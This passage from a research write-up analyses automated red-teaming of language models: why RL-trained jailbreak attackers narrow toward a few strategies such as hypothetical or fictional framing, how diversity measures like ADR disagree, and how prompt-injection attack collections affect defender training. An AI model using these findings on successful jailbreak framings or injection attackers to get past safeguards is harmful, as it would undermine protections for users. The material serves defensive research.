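But the runs ended with different mixes of successful strategies. In Run 1, hypothetical framing made up 79% of successes. In Run 3, it made up 32%, and three other families made up between 17% and 30% each. The effective strategy count, the measure used earlier for self-play, ended at about two in Run 1 and about four in Run 3, yet their ADRs were almost the same. ADR measures how much an attacker's attempts at one goal resemble each other, so it is a poor guide to how many strategies the attacker has.

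### Six possible causes

In a second study, Tava looked for the cause by comparing the original arrangement with two others for 24 attacker updates each. One froze the defender in its untrained state, and the other halved the attacker's learning rate. All three started from the same models and random seed.

| | Co-trained | Frozen defender | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
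| ADR after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Attacks that succeed after 12 | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Attacks that succeed after 24 | 84% | 67% | 53% |

After 12 updates, co-training seemed to have preserved most of the attacker's variety. After 24, the difference had almost disappeared.

Tava considered six explanations for the narrowing:

| Possible cause | How it would work | What happened |
|---|---|---|
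| Defender training | The defender learns to refuse some attacks, so fewer kinds still work | The attacker narrowed even with a frozen defender |
| Unequal success | Some attacks work better than others, even if nobody trains the defender | They did in all three runs |
| Success-only reward | Training repeats what worked, so it becomes more common | The records fit this, but no experiment changed the reward |
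| Choice of training examples | Each update uses at most 512 attacks, which might favour one kind | The chosen attacks were as varied as the rest |
| Very large updates | A few big jumps push the attacker into a corner | The half-rate attacker had no large jumps and still lost 30% of its spread |
| The measure itself | ADR falls for reasons unrelated to strategy, such as longer attacks | Length accounts for part of the fall |

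Large updates could still have made the narrowing start earlier. The frozen-defender run had by far the largest update, its second, and was also the first to narrow.

Halving the learning rate protected variety less than the results after 12 updates suggest. The half-rate attacker had kept its variety by then, but only 16% of its attacks worked, so it had not learned much yet. When Tava compared the runs at points where 40% to 50% of attacks succeeded, average ADR was 0.93 with co-training, 0.75 with the half rate and 0.68 with the frozen defender. These averages are rough because each comes from at most four points in training.

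### How much the defender helped

Tava concludes that defender updates delayed the narrowing by about six attacker updates. ADR first fell below 0.75 at update 10 with the frozen defender and at update 16 with co-training. But in the first study, which used the same co-training setup, ADR first fell below 0.75 at updates 12, 10 and 11. Using those figures, co-training delayed the narrowing by at most two updates.

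The frozen defender's ADR still looks unusually low at update 12, at 0.50 compared with an average of 0.76 (standard deviation 0.09) across the four co-trained runs. Chance could account for some of this gap, because there was only one frozen run. That run and its co-trained counterpart had identical settings until the co-trained defender's first update, which came after the attacker's second, and their ADRs already differed by 0.16 by then.

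The defender in these experiments was also too weak to make overused attacks stop working, which is how self-play is supposed to restore variety. In the co-trained run, attacks with the most common opening succeeded against the current defender 35% of the time in updates 7 to 12 and 62% of the time in updates 19 to 24, so the attacker had no incentive to switch.

Each defender update took only about 12 training steps, so the study provides little evidence about a defender that learns faster. Tava also did not try several different defenders, an approach that helped in OpenAI's self-play experiments.

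### Evidence against the success-only reward

The best evidence that the reward drives the narrowing comes from comparing successful attacks with all the attacks written for the same goals. If the successful ones are more alike, training on them should push the attacker toward a narrower range of attacks. Tava made this comparison at all 72 attacker updates of the first study. Successful attacks were closer together every time, usually by 10% to 30%, including at the first update, before training had changed the attacker.

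New attacks also succeeded more often when they resembled earlier successful ones. Tava matched each attack with the most similar attack on the same goal from the previous round. Attacks whose match had succeeded were 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed during the first 12 updates, and 10 to 14 points more likely afterward. The advantage was about the same against a frozen defender, and co-training didn't noticeably reduce it, even immediately after a defender update.

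By the end, between 83% and 88% of the co-trained attacker's training attacks began with the same four words. Attacks with this opening worked 62% of the time, while the rest worked 52% of the time. The attacker had largely given up approaches that worked nearly as often, as in the earlier simplified example with patterns A and B.

Such small advantages are enough to cause narrowing in that simplified attacker. If a pattern's share grows in proportion to its successes, a lead of 62% to 52% in success rate takes it from a tenth of the output to 85% in about 22 rounds. A lead of 35% to 21%, as in updates 7 to 12, would take about eight. In the co-trained run, the common opening went from at most 16% of attacks to at least 83% between updates 11 and 21. The observed differences in success could therefore produce narrowing at roughly the observed speed on their own.

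The argument still has gaps. If the reward amplifies whatever succeeds, an attack family that is overrepresented among the successes in one round should become more common in the next. The correlation between the two was close to zero in the first study's runs (0.15, 0.09 and −0.01) and stronger in the second study (between 0.30 and 0.65). Tava also didn't measure whether an update made a particular successful attack more likely, which would test the link directly.

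It is also unclear why some attacks succeed more often. The defender may be weak against fiction, or the judge may too often count a fictional crime as a harmful response. If the judge is making that error, the attacker is narrowing toward attacks that are scored wrongly. One classifier scored everything, and nobody checked its verdicts by hand. The comparison also uses only one run per arrangement, one embedding model, single-message attacks and fairly small models.

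The obvious next experiment is to change only the reward. The novelty rewards of 2023 and 2024 are one candidate, though attackers have often earned them by rewording earlier attacks.

### Measures that disagree

Tava's attackers lost about half their variety as measured by embedding distance, but almost none as measured by word overlap. In the co-trained and frozen-defender runs, the average embedding distance between attacks on the same goal fell from 0.211 to about 0.109. Tava also measured the Jaccard distance between the three-word sequences in each pair of attacks, which is 1 minus the share of all their distinct sequences that appear in both. This distance started at 0.95 and stayed within 4% of that value.

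Comparing word sequences is nearly useless for this purpose because even a close paraphrase can share none with the original. For example, "Write the diary entry of a reader who has just finished the last chapter" and "Compose what a member notes in her journal after the final page" have a Jaccard distance of 1. The first request also has a distance of 1 from a question about one of the suspects, so the measure treats a paraphrase and a new strategy as equally different.

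Another problem with embedding distance is that longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings. In the first study, the average distance before training was between 0.24 and 0.26 for the shortest third of pairs and about 0.20 for the longest third. Attacks grew longer during training, roughly doubling in length in two of the three runs, so ADR would have fallen somewhat even if the attackers had kept the same strategies.

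Tava corrected for this by comparing only pairs of similar length, which raised the final ADRs in the first study from 0.61–0.63 to 0.68–0.72. The correction is uncertain, because in the second study it raised the co-trained attacker's final ADR from 0.55 to 0.68, but only from 0.52 to 0.54 when the same attacker wrote a fresh set of attacks. Length probably explains some of the loss in every run, but the amount can't be determined from these data.

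Strategy counts and embedding distance can move in opposite directions. In one run from the first study, the mix of strategy families became more even during training, equivalent to an increase from 2.5 equally used families to 3.6. Meanwhile, the average embedding distance between attacks with the same goal and family fell from 0.208 to 0.130. The attacker was using more kinds of strategy but varying each one less. That might be enough for a developer looking for new kinds of weakness, but not for one who wants many examples of each kind for training.

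The family labels aren't an independent check either, because the program used the same embedding model as ADR to assign each attack to the family with the closest description. It also gave only one label to attacks that combined several techniques.

The narrowing looks milder when measured by near-copies, which Tava defined as attacks on the same goal with a similarity above 0.95. In the first study, their share rose from less than 5% to between 13% and 21%. Most attacks were therefore still not near-copies, although many could have been variations on one template.

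Measuring the variety of attacks and the variety of strategies separately can reduce the confusion. TreeTeaming, by Li and colleagues, scores the first by comparing the images and wording of finished attacks, and the second by comparing written descriptions of the strategies. A method can then score well on one measure and badly on the other, as Tava's attackers would if their strategies were written down.

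### Comparing different attack methods

The choice of measure matters even more when researchers compare methods that work in different ways. *OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts 37 attack methods, including PAIR, AutoDAN-Turbo and Rainbow Teaming, into one program so that researchers can run them under similar conditions. A low diversity score in a benchmark like this could be due to the method, its new implementation or the measure.

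Rainbow Teaming's archive gets much of its variety from covering ten types of harm. If a benchmark gives Rainbow Teaming one goal at a time, that part of the variety disappears. If the new implementation returns only the best attack for each goal, there are no other attacks on that goal to compare it with. A measure like ADR, which only compares attacks on the same goal, would miss the differences between rows even in an archive produced by the original program.

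A researcher could test these explanations by running the original program and the new one on the same goals, then scoring both sets of attacks on several measures of variety. If the two programs differ on every measure, the implementation is probably responsible. If both score well on one measure and badly on another, the disagreement is about what counts as variety.

The relation between variety and success also depends on what the researcher compares. Across the checkpoints of Tava's first study, ADR and first-attempt success were negatively correlated (−0.84 to −0.91). But both changed steadily with training time, so the correlation doesn't show that low variety causes success or that an attacker must choose between variety and success.

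### When repetition matters

By the end of Tava's second study, all three attackers succeeded on every goal within eight attempts. The narrowing was therefore no drawback for a team that only wants to know whether a model can produce each of 26 harmful responses.

Narrowing matters more when a developer uses the attacks for training. In the co-trained run, hypothetical framing made up 16% of the attacks used to train the defender in the first round and 56% in the sixth. Each round had 64 attacks, so the sixth included only about 28 from all other families combined. The defender learned to prefer refusals on nearly all its training examples, but the attacker's success rate didn't fall.

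Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that the narrow range of attacks also limited their own defender. Training against the 14-billion-parameter attacker lowered the rate of harmful responses on HarmBench from 18.8% to 4.7%, the same rate as with AdvGame, an earlier method that trains attacker and defender together. On jailbreaks that people had used in practice, the rate fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%, while AdvGame's defender reached 10.3%. AdvGame uses a different training algorithm, so attack variety may not explain the gap. Still, one would expect this pattern from a defender trained mostly on prompts that pose as requests from novelists.

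Repetition can also mislead a team that only tests a model. In Wang and colleagues' OpenRT tests, Grok 4.1 Fast gave harmful responses to 1.5% of attacks from one multi-turn method, RedQueen, and to 90.5% of attacks from another, X-Teaming. A team whose attacker had settled on attacks like RedQueen's would have thought the model very safe. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues make the general point in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that defences that look strong in fixed tests can fail against attackers that adapt to them.

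### Training on more prompt injections

In November 2026, Zorz reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that agents trained on a larger collection of attacks were easier to hijack in three of four tests. The report was about PIPETTE, in which He and colleagues compared the attackers RL-Hammer and PISmith before building their own.

The experiment had three stages:

1. Each attacker trained for 250 steps against two small open models, Qwen3-4B and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. It worked on 560 combinations of a user's task and an injected one, and the researchers saved every attack that succeeded.
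2. They trained copies of the models to resist each collection. Some copies learned by imitating the actions of an agent that had seen no injection. Others learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection.
3. They tested the trained models on 40 combinations from a different benchmark, using three attack methods that had played no part in training. One was fixed, and the other two could revise their attacks about 250 times per task.

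PISmith was clearly more successful than RL-Hammer on Qwen3-4B. It hijacked 68.75% of the training tasks at least once and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer hijacked 33.39% and produced 4,282. The two were close on Llama, with 1,783 attacks from PISmith and 1,671 from RL-Hammer.

The table shows how many of the 40 test tasks each trained model failed under whichever of the three attack methods did best. The last column is for PIPETTE's own attacker, which uses a dictionary-based reward for new strategies.

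| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

The "three of four" result is weak evidence because only the first row has a large difference between RL-Hammer and PISmith, and that difference is only about two standard errors. The other three rows differ by one or two tasks. On Llama, PISmith's collection was only 7% larger, so the Llama rows hardly test the effect of collection size.

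The researchers compared collections of attacks from two different attackers. They did not test whether adding more attacks to a collection makes the defence worse. Both comparisons were between trained models, so the result doesn't show that training on PISmith's attacks was worse than no training.

He and colleagues deliberately chose 40 hard test tasks on which simple attacks had already hijacked an undefended Qwen3-4B, so the failure rates shouldn't be read as rates for ordinary use.

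The training method mattered at least as much as the attacks. With PISmith's collection, Qwen3-4B failed 19 tasks after reinforcement learning but only five after imitation. However, imitation also reduced the share of tasks the model completed without any attack from 61.9% to 53.6%, while reinforcement learning reduced it only to 60.8%.

### Whether repetition explains the weaker defence

He and colleagues argue that PISmith's extra successes came from using the same few strategies on more tasks. To test this, they grouped each attacker's successes by when they were found and built a new strategy dictionary after every 25 training steps. A language model then rated, from 0 to 1, how well the strategies found so far explained attacks from the fixed test method. An attacker that kept finding useful new strategies should have a rising score.

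RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama, while PIPETTE's attacker reached about 0.60 and 0.77. PISmith's score stopped improving or fell after its first two dictionaries, which cover only the first 50 of its 250 steps. These results fit the idea that the two older attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, spent most of their training repeating attacks.

The evidence isn't conclusive. The score covers only strategies found in one other attack method, so it can miss useful strategies that an attacker discovers. PIPETTE's attacker also has an advantage on this measure because it trained on a reward from the same kind of rating. Nobody has compared the ratings with human judgements. He and colleagues say they haven't established that low coverage is the only cause of the weaker defences.

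PIPETTE's results rule out the simplest reading of the news report, that a larger collection of attacks is harmful. Its attacker produced more successful attacks than the other two on both models (8,299 and 2,112), and the models trained on those attacks failed the fewest tasks in every row. Over the four rows, they failed 15 of 160 tests, compared with 33 for models trained on RL-Hammer's attacks and 43 for those trained on PISmith's.

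A cleaner test would draw both training sets from a single attacker's collection. The researchers could train one model on 2,000 of PISmith's attacks chosen at random, and another on 2,000 chosen to include as many strategies as possible. Because the attacker and the number of attacks would be the same, any difference in the defence would come from the choice of attacks.

PIPETTE also comes closest so far to testing a change in the reward, which Tava's work did not do. Its attacker covered more strategies without becoming less successful, which suggests that rewarding new strategies can reduce narrowing with little loss of success. But PIPETTE's attacker also trained on 12 tasks at each step, compared with four for RL-Hammer and PISmith, so some of its advantage may have come from the extra tasks.
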